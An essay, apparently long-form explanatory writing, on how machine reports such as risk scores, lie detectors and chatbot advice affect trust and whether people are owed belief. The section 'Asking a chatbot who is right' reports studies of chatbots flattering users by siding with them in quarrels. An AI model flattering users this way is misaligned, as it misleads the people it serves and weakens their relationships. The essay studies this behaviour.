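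The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Other critics think it is too early to regulate a problem that has hardly arisen. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts already receive AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Some litigators have warned that judges accept it at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If they are right, a low number of recorded disputes is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a defendant who cannot question the software has little basis for a dispute.

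The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether a rule is necessary. That autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a party in a federal trial has no right under Rule 707, but can demand that the other side show what the software's output is and that it is relevant, and can challenge any expert who relies on it.

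The rule would not help people like Loomis even if the judiciary adopts it. State courts have their own rules of evidence, and the federal rules mostly do not apply to bail or sentencing, where judges use risk scores.

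## Does reliance on machine reports weaken trust between people?

The right to dispute a machine's report may get a mistake corrected without repairing the damage to trust. Suppose the woman in the neurology clinic convinces the nurse that the warning about suicide was wrong. She may still say less at her next appointment, now that she knows software searches her records for signs of danger. The nurse may get used to looking at the screen before she looks at the patient. A man in the waiting room who hears about the warning may decide not to mention his own bad nights.

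Trusting someone here means relying on what they say or do without checking it. Machine reports could make the person being checked, the person checking, and bystanders who learn that checking is normal less trusting. No long-run field study settles whether they do. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments or from older monitoring without AI.

### How people respond to being checked

People may take a check as a sign of distrust and become less cooperative. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in 2006 with a two-player game. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to the other, the principal, who received two points for each point given. The principal could leave the amount to the agent or impose a minimum. When the available minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of 17.5 points if the principal imposed it and 23 if the principal did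 not. The minimum forced selfish agents to give something but made many others less generous.

Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the 10-point version and also found hidden costs of control, although they called their replication unsuccessful. In 2012 they and Katrin Schmelz reported four repetitions with 476 participants. Control usually reduced goodwill toward the principal, but not by enough to outweigh what the minimum secured.

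This result may not fully apply to AI, because the principal in the game chose to control one particular agent. A hospital that runs software on every patient's records does not single anyone out, so patients may resent it less.

Research on families suggests that monitoring can also make people more secretive. In 2000 Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr studied 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. The parents who knew most about their children's lives were mainly those whose children told them things, and parents' questions and rules mattered much less. In 2013 Skyler Hawk and colleagues reported on 497 Dutch teenagers they had followed for three years. When teenagers felt their parents were invading their privacy, the parents knew less about them a year later. Mothers seemed to know less because the teenagers had become more secretive. Following families over time makes it less likely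 that secrecy came first and led parents to snoop, but it can't rule out other causes.

Those parents mostly listened at doors or went through belongings. Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues studied software instead, analysing 736 reviews that children had posted of parental control apps. The children gave one star out of five in 76% of the reviews, and many complained that the app had damaged their relationship with their parents. Children who don't mind such an app have little reason to review it, so the percentage is weak evidence about children in general.

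Schools use similar software. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, 58% of students agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because someone might be monitoring them online. Some may only have become more polite. But if students who are thinking about suicide also stop writing about it, the software will miss them, and so will a teacher who might otherwise have read about it in an essay.

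Adults hide things from officials for similar reasons. The sociologist Kelley Fong interviewed 83 poor mothers in Rhode Island for a 2019 study. Many hid problems at home from doctors, teachers and social workers because they feared a report to child protection services. Fong did not ask about risk scores, but scores based on public records give parents another reason to be careful. A mother who avoids a clinic also leaves fewer records, so her score may be less accurate. Many patients in the survey by Levy and colleagues withheld information to keep it out of their medical records. No study seems to have tested whether patients say less after learning that software will score them.

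A person's trust may also depend on whether anyone listens before challenging what they say. *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine* (Bortolotti, 2025) discusses a British student, called Robert in the research, whose university counsellors sent him to an emergency department. When he said he felt miserable and suicidal, the practitioner pointed out that his expression varied and he sometimes smiled, and suggested that his plans for the evening showed he would not have ended his life. Robert later returned twice, once for suicidal thoughts and once after an overdose, but he told the researchers he would not have gone back if his counsellors had not told him to.

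Researchers chose Robert's case because the conversation had gone badly, and nobody can tell whether a better one would have prevented the overdose. Bortolotti also cites interviews in which patients who felt threatened by mental health services said they had lied, become passive or stopped engaging. No software contradicted these patients, but a practitioner with a face-reading system could make the same objection to Robert's account and cite a number to support it.

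### When people expect a machine to catch them

Some people answer more candidly when they think a machine can detect their true attitudes. In 1971 Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a technique they called the bogus pipeline, in which researchers attach participants to a fake device and convince them that it can do this. In an early test by Sigall and Richard Page, white American students described Black Americans less favourably when attached to the device. Neal Roese and David Jamieson pooled 31 studies in 1993 and concluded that the technique reduces people's tendency to give answers that make them look good.

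In 2003, Michele Alexander and Terri Fisher asked 201 students about their sex lives, after leading some of them to believe they were attached to a lie detector. Women in that group reported an average of 4.4 sexual partners, compared with 3.4 among women who answered anonymously and 2.6 among women who thought another student might see their answers. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

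A less flattering answer is not always more accurate. Participants may give the answer they expect from the machine, as people did when a sham brain scanner reported their attitude to charity. Still, women probably had more reason to understate their number of partners than to exaggerate it.

The bogus pipeline findings are compatible with the research on families. Participants attached to the device had already agreed to answer questions, and they risked at most some embarrassment by being frank. A mother who fears losing her children, or a patient who fears a stay in a psychiatric ward, can avoid the question by staying away. A machine may therefore get more truth from people who have to answer and have little to lose, but less from people who can leave. Even when it makes people more honest, it gives them no reason to trust the person asking.

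### Checking instead of asking

The nurse may also lose by relying on the score. She asks fewer questions, so she gets less practice at asking them and fewer chances to find out which patients she could have believed.

Asking people for their own view is hard to replace. *ASIDE* (2026), a study of couples in conflict, cites 25 earlier experiments on how well people understand one another. Participants judged another person more accurately after getting that person's view directly, but not after being told to imagine it. A nurse who reads a patient's score and then imagines how the patient feels has skipped asking the patient, the step that improved accuracy.

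The best evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopies. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from noticing that a patient has hesitated.

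Software can also give people more time to listen. Some of the British social workers who used AI to take notes felt more present in meetings, and the risk score in Larimer County may have let workers concentrate on what a caller had alleged. Researchers have not yet tested whether people who use machine reports for years get better or worse at questioning and listening.

### Asking a chatbot who is right

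People also consult machines about partners and friends. When a man tells a chatbot about a quarrel and asks whether his girlfriend was being unreasonable, the reply is a machine report about her based only on his word. She cannot correct his account and may not know he asked. A participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young American adults, described using such replies before confronting someone: "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident."

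The chatbot might have agreed with the other person too. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who is at fault. They gave four chatbots two versions of each quarrel, one from each side, and asked only whether the narrator was in the wrong. The table shows how often a chatbot said that neither narrator was.

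| | Public website | Interface for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

The chatbots had no other way to indicate that neither side was at fault, so some of these answers may be reasonable. But the forum's members had blamed one side in every quarrel. Companies have released newer models since the test in spring 2026. Most research on chatbot flattery uses the developer interface, so it may underestimate how much flattery ordinary users of some chatbots encounter.

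Flattering replies from an AI can make people less willing to repair a relationship after a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with an AI that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. Those it endorsed rated themselves more in the right than those it criticized, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, a reduction of about 10%.

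In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Endorsement reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%. It had the same effect whether participants thought it came from an AI or from a person, even though they trusted the AI less. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, about 50% of participants who had received endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

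These experiments compared endorsement with criticism, not with a neutral reply, so part of the gap could come from criticism making people more apologetic. More apologies are also not always better. In the experiment with real quarrels, nobody knew who had been right, and a woman whose partner bullies her may be better off if she stops apologizing.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less. This makes it less likely that one flattering conversation turns people against their friends. But the researchers measured blame, while Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured willingness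 to make up, so the results do not contradict each other.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer experiment with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal problems with an AI 12 times over three weeks, while a control group did not use one. Participants who used the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral AI. They spent as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family.

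The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had chosen topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship. They suggest that an AI that always responds with understanding makes friends seem harder work by comparison. If so, a chatbot could weaken people's reliance on their friends without criticizing those friends.

### Suspicion among bystanders

People who learn that machine reports are common may change their behavior even if they have never been the subject of one. In 2025 The New York Times described American students who recorded their screens while writing essays because they expected that their word would not be enough if a detector later flagged their work as AI-written.

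People might suspect others more readily once they know a machine could expose a lie. Von Schenk and colleagues found no clear sign of this in their lie-detection experiment, but it lasted only one session, and people may need longer to change their habits.

Researchers know more about how people react when they suspect that AI helped to write a message. Being checked is different, but in both cases people learn that they may no longer be able to rely on ordinary signs of honesty or effort. In 2019 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to read Airbnb hosts' profiles and say how much they trusted the hosts. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), participants trusted the hosts about equally when all the profiles had AI labels and when all had human labels. When the labels were mixed, participants trusted the hosts with AI labels less. The researchers called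 this the replicant effect. It suggests that distrust may fade if everyone uses AI, or at least that people stop treating its use as a bad sign about one person.

In 2023 Jess Hohenstein and colleagues had pairs of strangers chat using an app that could suggest AI-generated replies. People who used the suggestions wrote more positively, and their partners rated them as more cooperative. But people gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using the suggestions. The researchers controlled who could use the suggestions but not whom participants suspected, so some participants may have disliked their partner first and suspected AI use afterwards.

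Readers often suspect the wrong people of using AI. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) cites several studies in which most people could not reliably tell AI-written text from human writing and often relied on misleading signs such as wordiness or grammatical errors. Someone who naturally writes long, formal messages may therefore lose a reader's trust without having used AI.

The effect also varies with the kind of message. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* reports no such effect for text messages. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) describes an email study in which people trusted writers less after learning that AI had been involved, though their stated opinions of AI did not always match their reactions. AI can even protect a relationship. According to *Social Media Clones* (2025), when a conversation goes badly, people may put some of the blame on the AI instead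 of on their partner.

Writing an apology takes thought, so a reader can learn something about the writer from it. AI can make such messages less informative. In the experiments reported in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants judged that messages with an AI label revealed less about the sender's moral character. However, the participants were responding to imagined situations, and a friend who knows the sender well has other evidence of their character.

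*Are you an AI?* (2026) reports that crisis counselling clients suspected their counsellor of using AI in 0.8% of conversations in June 2024 and 2.6% in March 2025. Clients often became suspicious after the counsellor gave impersonal or repetitive replies or did not answer a question directly. Counsellors reassured the client in 975 of 1,157 such conversations. In the other 182, they steered the client back to the original problem, and 95 of those clients kept asking, became frustrated or left. Suspicion was still rare, and the increase may reflect growing awareness of chatbots more than any loss of trust in counsellors. But clients who spend the first few minutes checking that they are talking to a person have less time to get help.

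### Can reliable checks help strangers trust each other?

Strangers lack the years of experience with each other that friends can rely on, so without a check they may refuse to deal with each other or fall back on prejudice. In 2020 Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang reported experiments in which they sent Airbnb hosts booking requests from invented guests. Hosts accepted guests with typically Black names 19 percentage points less often than guests with typically white names when the guests had no reviews, but the researchers found no significant difference when the guests had one positive review.

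Removing a check can reduce trust rather than increase it. New Jersey and New York City barred employers from asking about criminal records on job application forms. In 2018 Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr reported sending about 15,000 invented applications before and after the change. Among employers who had previously asked about records, white applicants received 7% more replies than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Employers who could no longer ask seem to have guessed from an applicant's race whether the applicant had a record.

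This is a strong argument for checks that are accurate and that honest people can pass. A review or a criminal record reports something that happened, but much of the software described here guesses at what someone feels, intends or will do. Suppose everyone's statements have to go through von Schenk and colleagues' text classifier and, as in the earlier example, one statement in ten is a lie. Without the classifier, a listener could be 90% sure of any statement. With it, the listener could be 96% sure of a statement that passed but only 84% sure of one that failed. The classifier would therefore raise trust in 476 of every 900 honest speakers by about six percentage points and lower it in the other 424 by about as much.

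Even an accurate check can make it harder for people to be trusted without one. Suppose four tenants have reliability scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and can choose whether to show them. A landlord who sees no scores expects the average, 60, so the tenants with 90 and 70 gain by showing theirs. The two who remain average 40, so the tenant with 50 also gains by showing hers. The landlord can now work out that the last tenant has a low score. The law professor Scott Peppet warned in 2011 that personal data could "unravel" in this way. Once most people agree to a check, a person who refuses on principle appears to be hiding a bad result.

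People may also credit the check for someone's good behaviour. In experiments published in 2002, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan let pairs of participants make contracts before deciding whether to trust each other with money. Binding contracts produced cooperation, but when the researchers removed them, trust fell below the level among people whose earlier contracts had not been binding. Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that participants had credited the contract for their partner's good behaviour. A landlord who sees a score for every tenant may likewise learn that high-scoring tenants pay their rent without learning that he could have taken their word for it.

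## Is a person owed belief even when the machine is more accurate?

A landlord who trusts only scores may wrong an honest tenant by refusing to take her word. Experiments can't settle whether he does, because it is a moral question. Philosophers disagree about it, partly because they have different views of what people are doing when they tell someone something.

The question is hard when the machine is the better source. Suppose the patient still says she is well, but the nurse in the clinic knows of a fair test in which the software predicted suicide attempts better than patients' own answers did.

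### Credibility in proportion to accuracy

One answer is that the nurse should believe whichever source is more often right. As an argument, it runs:

1. Someone who wants the truth should give each source as much credibility as its record justifies.
2. On this question, the software has a better record than people in the patient's position.
3. So when the two conflict, the nurse should believe the software.

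The argument treats everyone alike, and it seems obviously right in ordinary cases. For example, a man who says he has no fever has no grounds to complain if his doctor trusts the thermometer instead.

Lalumera defends a moderate view, in which a test deserves priority over a person's word in proportion to its accuracy, but never absolute priority. A laboratory pregnancy test is about 99% accurate, so a doctor can reasonably put it above a woman's statement that she is not pregnant. A physical examination for torn cartilage in the knee is about 70% accurate, so it should not override the patient's account. No psychiatric software is nearly as accurate as the pregnancy test, and Lalumera doubts that any ever will be.

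Whether to believe a test over a person also depends on how often the person is right. Suppose one in 200 women who tell a clinic they cannot be pregnant is mistaken, and the test is right for 99% of pregnant women and 99% of those who are not. About two thirds of the positive results in this group would then be false, so a doctor should repeat a positive test before doubting the woman.

Lalumera also separates the diagnosis from the decision. If a highly accurate scan shows a torn knee, the patient still decides with the doctor whether to have surgery or live with the injury. A more accurate diagnosis does not give the software or the doctor the right to decide what the patient should do about it.

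In 2023, Melissa McCradden and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which a patient comes to a psychiatric emergency department with suicidal thoughts and asks for urgent help. Software rates the immediate danger as low, partly because of an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and the staff refer the patient to outpatient care. McCradden's group says this wrongs the patient as a source of knowledge. Lalumera calls it bad medicine, because the staff gave the tool more weight than its accuracy justified.

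Lalumera is right that such software doesn't force clinicians to misuse it, but a hospital choosing a tool also has to consider how its staff will probably behave. In the Australian experiment described earlier, a red alert influenced pharmacists far more than any fact about the patient did.

### Fricker's account of injustice

Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* explains how a listener can wrong a speaker by disbelieving her. One of its main examples comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white woman falsely accuses Tom Robinson, a Black man, of rape. The evidence supports Robinson, but the all-white jury will not take a Black man's word and convicts him.

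For Fricker, a mistaken doubt is a testimonial injustice only if it comes from prejudice, which she defines as a judgement that resists contrary evidence, typically because the person making it has some emotional investment in it. If the jurors had doubted Robinson because they confused him with a known liar, they would have made an error without doing him this kind of wrong.

The wrong is in how the listener treats the speaker. A doctor can learn from a patient's sweating and from what she tells him, but she acts as an informant only when she tells him something. A prejudiced listener treats her as merely a source of information, like the sweat.

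This can happen even when the speaker loses nothing else. Symons and Alvarado give an example from the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*. A teacher applies for a scholarship on behalf of Chris, a Black pupil. The scholarship is for children of single parents who rent their homes. Chris tells her that he has two parents and that they own their house. "Sure you do," she replies. Chris stands to gain from her mistake, but she still disbelieves him about his own family because of a stereotype.

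### From prejudice to risk scores

Pozzi extends Fricker's account to the opioid risk scores that American doctors see. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Listeners rely on signs of whether a speaker is trustworthy. In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was one.
2. Doctors treat a patient's risk score as such a sign.
3. The score is a poor guide to whether this particular patient is telling the truth, since it rests on patterns in a whole population.
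4. A doctor who believes a patient less because of a poor sign does her an injustice.

The argument matters most for conditions such as chronic pain, where the doctor has little evidence except the patient's word. If an X-ray shows a broken bone, the doctor doesn't need a sign that the patient is trustworthy.

Pozzi accepts that doctors may disbelieve a patient for a good reason, so Pozzi's argument depends on the score being a bad reason. This brings Pozzi closer to Lalumera than their conclusions suggest. If a score were an excellent guide to a patient's honesty, the argument would not show that relying on it was unjust.

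Pozzi adds that a score can do more damage than one prejudiced doctor. A colleague may notice the doctor's prejudice and correct it, but every doctor who treats the patient sees the same score, as Kathryn found. Pozzi draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued that an institution can exclude people's testimony without anyone deciding to.

Byrnes and Spear (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice and Algorithmic Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare*, describe the patient's position as "two against one". Patients already have less authority than their doctors, and now they also face the authority that people tend to give to machines. But the doctor has often read the machine's score before judging the patient, so the two judgments aren't independent.

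Doctors and machines also do not always both contradict the patient. The software that read X-rays of arthritic knees, for instance, supported patients' reports of pain. Byrnes and Spear accept that software may do well at narrow tasks such as reading images. They worry more about broad judgements, such as whether to continue a patient's care.

Symons and Alvarado widen the idea beyond prejudice against a social group. For them, an injustice occurs when someone's credibility is wrongly reduced because of a marginal or subordinate position. In their example, a university dean is deciding whether to make a counter-offer to an art historian who has an offer from elsewhere. Commercial software indicates that her departure would not hurt the university's reputation. The dean follows the software over the objection of the historian's department head, who knows that art historians value exhibition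 catalogues and older work, which the software may not count.

If the dean had hired a consultant who knew nothing about art history and worked from a checklist, the head could have asked about the checklist and objected to it. She can't do that with the software because its methods are a trade secret. Symons and Alvarado conclude that the dean has done her a mild injustice. They also concede that if the software were the better judge, the head should defer to it and would suffer no harm of this kind.

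The role of the head of department's rank is less clear, because the dean may respect her but overrate the software. Another dean could test this by making the same objection. If the first dean listened to an equal but not to her, rank would be part of the explanation.

### Can a machine be prejudiced?

Fricker's definition of prejudice does not directly fit software, which has no emotional investment in a low opinion of anyone. Anyone who applies her account to a machine's report has to find the prejudice elsewhere, such as in the records the machine was trained on or the people who use it.

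The more familiar worry is that the records are biased. If police stop Black drivers more often than white drivers who drive the same way, a score that counts arrests will carry that difference into later decisions. Pozzi makes this objection to opioid scores, saying they use criminal history. But the manufacturer's published description of NarxCare lists only prescription data, so the objection may not apply to that product.

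People who use a score may be prejudiced even when the score is unbiased. If prejudice explains why Kentucky's judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, the judges treated those defendants unjustly by rejecting the machine's report.

Two commentators replied to Pozzi in 2023. George Gillett, writing from psychiatry, objected that the argument idealizes ordinary practice, because psychiatrists unfairly disbelieved patients long before they had software. Nguyen argued that the real problem is automation bias, which training could reduce.

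Replying to Gillett and Nguyen, Pozzi agrees with Gillett that ordinary medicine is full of such injustice, but argues that software changes the scale of the harm and the patient's chance of putting it right. Against Nguyen, Pozzi argues that even a sceptical doctor would find it hard to go against a score, because the law requires doctors to observe the system's recommendations. This overstates the legal duty. Pozzi's own article mentions 13 states that required clinicians to consult the prescription records, which a doctor can do without obeying a score. The fear of prosecution that some doctors report better supports Pozzi's claim.

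Hummel (2026) argues more generally in *Privilege Under Review* that critics have tended to presume prejudice when they need to show it. A doctor who trusts a computer too much has made a mistake, but the mistake may have nothing to do with who the patient is. The remedy also depends on the cause. Training in the limits of software may help a doctor who overrates it, but would do little for one who distrusts poor patients.

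Hummel also points out that low credibility can be deserved. The philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov gives the example of airline passengers, who care a great deal about how the pilot flies the plane but mostly know nothing about flying, so ignoring their advice does them no injustice. Patients resemble these passengers on some questions but not others. A patient may know little about her statistical risk of addiction, but she knows whether she took the tablets or gave them to her dog.

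Hummel proposes that critics ask two questions rather than presume an injustice. The first is whether the software has changed what people are trying to achieve, as when a clinic that set out to treat pain starts trying to reduce prescriptions. If it hasn't, critics should ask whether the software is more accurate than the judgement it would replace, and whether patients get better care.

By this standard, Hummel finds that NarxCare causes injustice because it wrongly flags patients who are disabled or in severe pain. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the demand for proof of prejudice. Poor accuracy shows that these patients deserved more credibility than they got, but not whether prejudice was the reason. Hummel could drop the requirement of prejudice, as Symons and Alvarado in effect do, or call the result a serious error and leave open whether it is an injustice in Fricker's sense.

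Hummel acknowledges another difficulty with conditions like fibromyalgia, which causes lasting pain although standard tests find nothing wrong. If officials accept only the kind of evidence that such tests provide, patients like these will struggle to prove that anyone has treated them unfairly.

### Telling someone as giving an assurance

All these arguments assume that a listener wrongs a speaker only by giving her less credibility than she deserves. Elizabeth Anscombe, in her 1979 essay "What Is It to Believe Someone?", and Richard Moran, in "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005), offer a different starting point. From their work one can build an argument that does not depend on the machine being inaccurate:

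1. A person who tells you something does more than supply evidence, as a footprint does. She gives you her assurance that it is true and makes herself answerable if it is not.
2. A listener who consults only a prediction leaves that assurance unanswered.
3. Doing so slights the speaker, even if the prediction is correct.

Anscombe distinguished believing a person from believing what the person says. If you think I am trying to deceive you but have my facts wrong, you may conclude that my statement is true without believing me. Similarly, if a patient says she is well and a nurse accepts this only because the patient's risk score is low, the nurse agrees with the patient without believing her. Experiments that count how often people agree with a machine's report cannot show whether they believed the person.

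In her 2008 book *Learning from Words*, Jennifer Lackey objects that an eavesdropper who overhears a reliable speaker has as good a reason to believe her as the person she is talking to, although she has given the eavesdropper no assurance. Lackey adds that an unreliable speaker's assurance is no reason to believe her. If Lackey is right, the assurance adds nothing to the evidence. It could still affect what the listener owes the speaker. In that case, the patient's assurance would give the nurse a reason to respond to her patient in a certain way, but no reason to think that the patient is right.

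People can also decline to rely on someone's word without insulting them. A shopkeeper who refuses credit to a stranger has not called him a liar. A border officer who meets hundreds of travellers a day is closer to the shopkeeper than to a friend, while a family doctor of twenty years is somewhere in between. The argument that a person is owed belief is therefore stronger for the doctor than for the border officer.

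A person's claim to be believed is strongest when she speaks about what she will do. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić discusses people who promise to do something difficult, such as giving up smoking, although they know that many who try will fail. Such a person is announcing a decision that she can carry out. When Glenn Rodríguez told the parole board about the life he meant to lead, answering with a failure rate for similar prisoners would have treated his decision as an event outside his control. But a parole board also acts for other people, who have not agreed to bear the risk of taking his word.

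### Wronging someone by what you believe

Rima Basu argues that a belief about a person can wrong them even if the believer never acts on it. In "Doxastic Wronging" (2019), Basu and Mark Schroeder describe a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months. He goes to a reception, drinks nothing and comes home proud of himself. Someone has spilled wine on his sleeve, and when his wife smells it, he can see that she thinks he has started drinking again. Basu and Schroeder think she owes him an apology for the belief itself.

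The obvious objection is that people should base their beliefs only on evidence. The smell of wine is evidence, and the wife can't ignore it because the conclusion would hurt. On this view, she may owe her husband tact or a chance to explain, but not belief. A listener who believed people out of kindness would also do a poor job of protecting anyone who depended on her getting the facts right, such as a child at risk.

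Basu and Schroeder argue that a belief takes more evidence to justify when it would wrong someone, but they do not recommend believing against the evidence. The smell might justify believing that wine had been near the husband, but not that he had drunk it. Critics such as Georgi Gardiner reply that ordinary standards of evidence, without a special moral one, already explain the mistake in most such cases. On their view, the wife has overlooked the ways a sober man can come home smelling of wine.

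The two sides often agree in practice about machine reports. On either view, a 3% risk of a suicide attempt does not justify believing that the nurse's patient is lying. The sides disagree when the evidence is strong but incomplete, such as when 90% of the people a system flags really are lying. Someone who follows the evidence alone will be 90% confident that the next person it flags is lying. Basu's argument suggests that the listener should still not believe that the person is lying, although it is unclear how much that would comfort an honest person who could tell that the listener was 90% sure.

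### When the statistics are right

A low estimate of someone's credibility can also be accurate. De Bruin (2025), in *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice*, does not object to every use of group statistics. If a random passer-by gives you medical advice, you may reasonably doubt it because few passers-by are doctors. If this one happens to be a doctor, your mistake is innocent.

Accurate statistics easily turn into inaccurate beliefs. De Bruin cites economists' work on the stereotype that people in Florida are old. About 17% of them are 65 or over, compared with 13% of all Americans, so the stereotype reflects a real difference but is false of most Floridians. The label "high risk" can lead people to make the same mistake about a patient.

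De Bruin is mainly concerned with self-fulfilling mistrust. The standard example is the sociologist Robert Merton's account of a bank run, in which customers believe a false rumour that their bank is failing and withdraw their savings, which causes it to fail. Fricker describes a similar pattern in the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Tom Ripley of murdering her fiancé, but the men around her dismiss her as an emotional woman. She grows so frustrated that she starts to sound as unreliable as they had assumed. Fricker adds that her later behaviour cannot justify their first judgement, because the evidence did not support it when they made it.

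The best evidence de Bruin cites is a 2017 study of French supermarket cashiers by Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente. Cashiers of North African and sub-Saharan African origin scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers when they worked under managers who were biased against minorities, most likely because those managers spent less time interacting with them. Under unbiased managers, they outperformed the other cashiers. A biased manager who measured his staff's performance would therefore have found accurate figures that seemed to support his low opinion of minority cashiers, without seeing that his own behavior had affected them.

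Opioid scores could start a similar loop. Suppose a doctor drops an honest patient because of her score. She looks for treatment elsewhere, and the software counts each new prescriber, so her score rises and the next doctor trusts her even less. The higher score seems to confirm the first doctor's suspicion, although she has still not misused anything. If she then gives up on doctors and buys opioids illegally, a test of the software would count her score as a correct prediction, and no measure of accuracy would show that the score had helped to cause the outcome. Researchers could look for such loops by hiding the scores of randomly chosen patients from their doctors, as the Wisconsin trial hid defendants' scores from judges.

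De Bruin grants that accurately judging a speaker unreliable is not the main wrong Fricker described. The harm is that people who are constantly doubted may lose confidence in what they know, or stop feeling that it matters to anyone. Their loss is hard to notice because by then other people's low opinion of them is accurate. On this account, the institutions that made a statistic accurate are at fault, even if a nurse who believes it may be blameless.

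### Being heard, being believed and the stakes

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that patients and defendants should get a hearing, but they disagree about its purpose. If belief should simply follow accuracy, a hearing is a way to collect information. Once tests had shown that people's answers didn't improve a prediction, the nurse could stop asking for that purpose, though on Lalumera's view she would still have to ask what the patient wanted to do. On the assurance view, the patient is entitled to a response to what she has said, even if her words don't change any probability. The nurse can respond without believing the patient by telling her about the warning, explaining why she is still worried about it, and asking what the patient thinks of it.

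Some people will find a fair hearing insufficient. A recovering alcoholic wants his wife to trust him as well as hear him out, because she is supposed to know him. A stranger at the border has a much stronger claim to a hearing than to trust. Even a hearing is worth little if the listener has already decided what to believe.

The stakes can be high for both sides. If someone would lose her children or her liberty because of a false accusation, then on a view like Basu's an official needs more evidence before disbelieving her. But if a child may be in danger, an official has reason to act on less evidence. An official can do both when acting does not require disbelief. Airport staff search every passenger without accusing any of them of smuggling, and a nurse can arrange a conversation with a psychiatrist while believing what her patient has said.

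That solution fails when the action is coercive. Doctors who hold a patient in hospital overnight against her will have overridden her word, even if they assure her that they believe it. Hummel would allow a benefit to her health to outweigh this kind of injustice in some circumstances, just as doctors sometimes treat people against their wishes. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, give fair treatment of people's knowledge a more basic role, because it helps keep medical AI under proper human control. Hummel thinks any such connection depends on the circumstances. They could all agree to hold a patient who was in great danger and still disagree about whether the doctors had wronged her, and whether they owed her an apology if she had been telling the truth.
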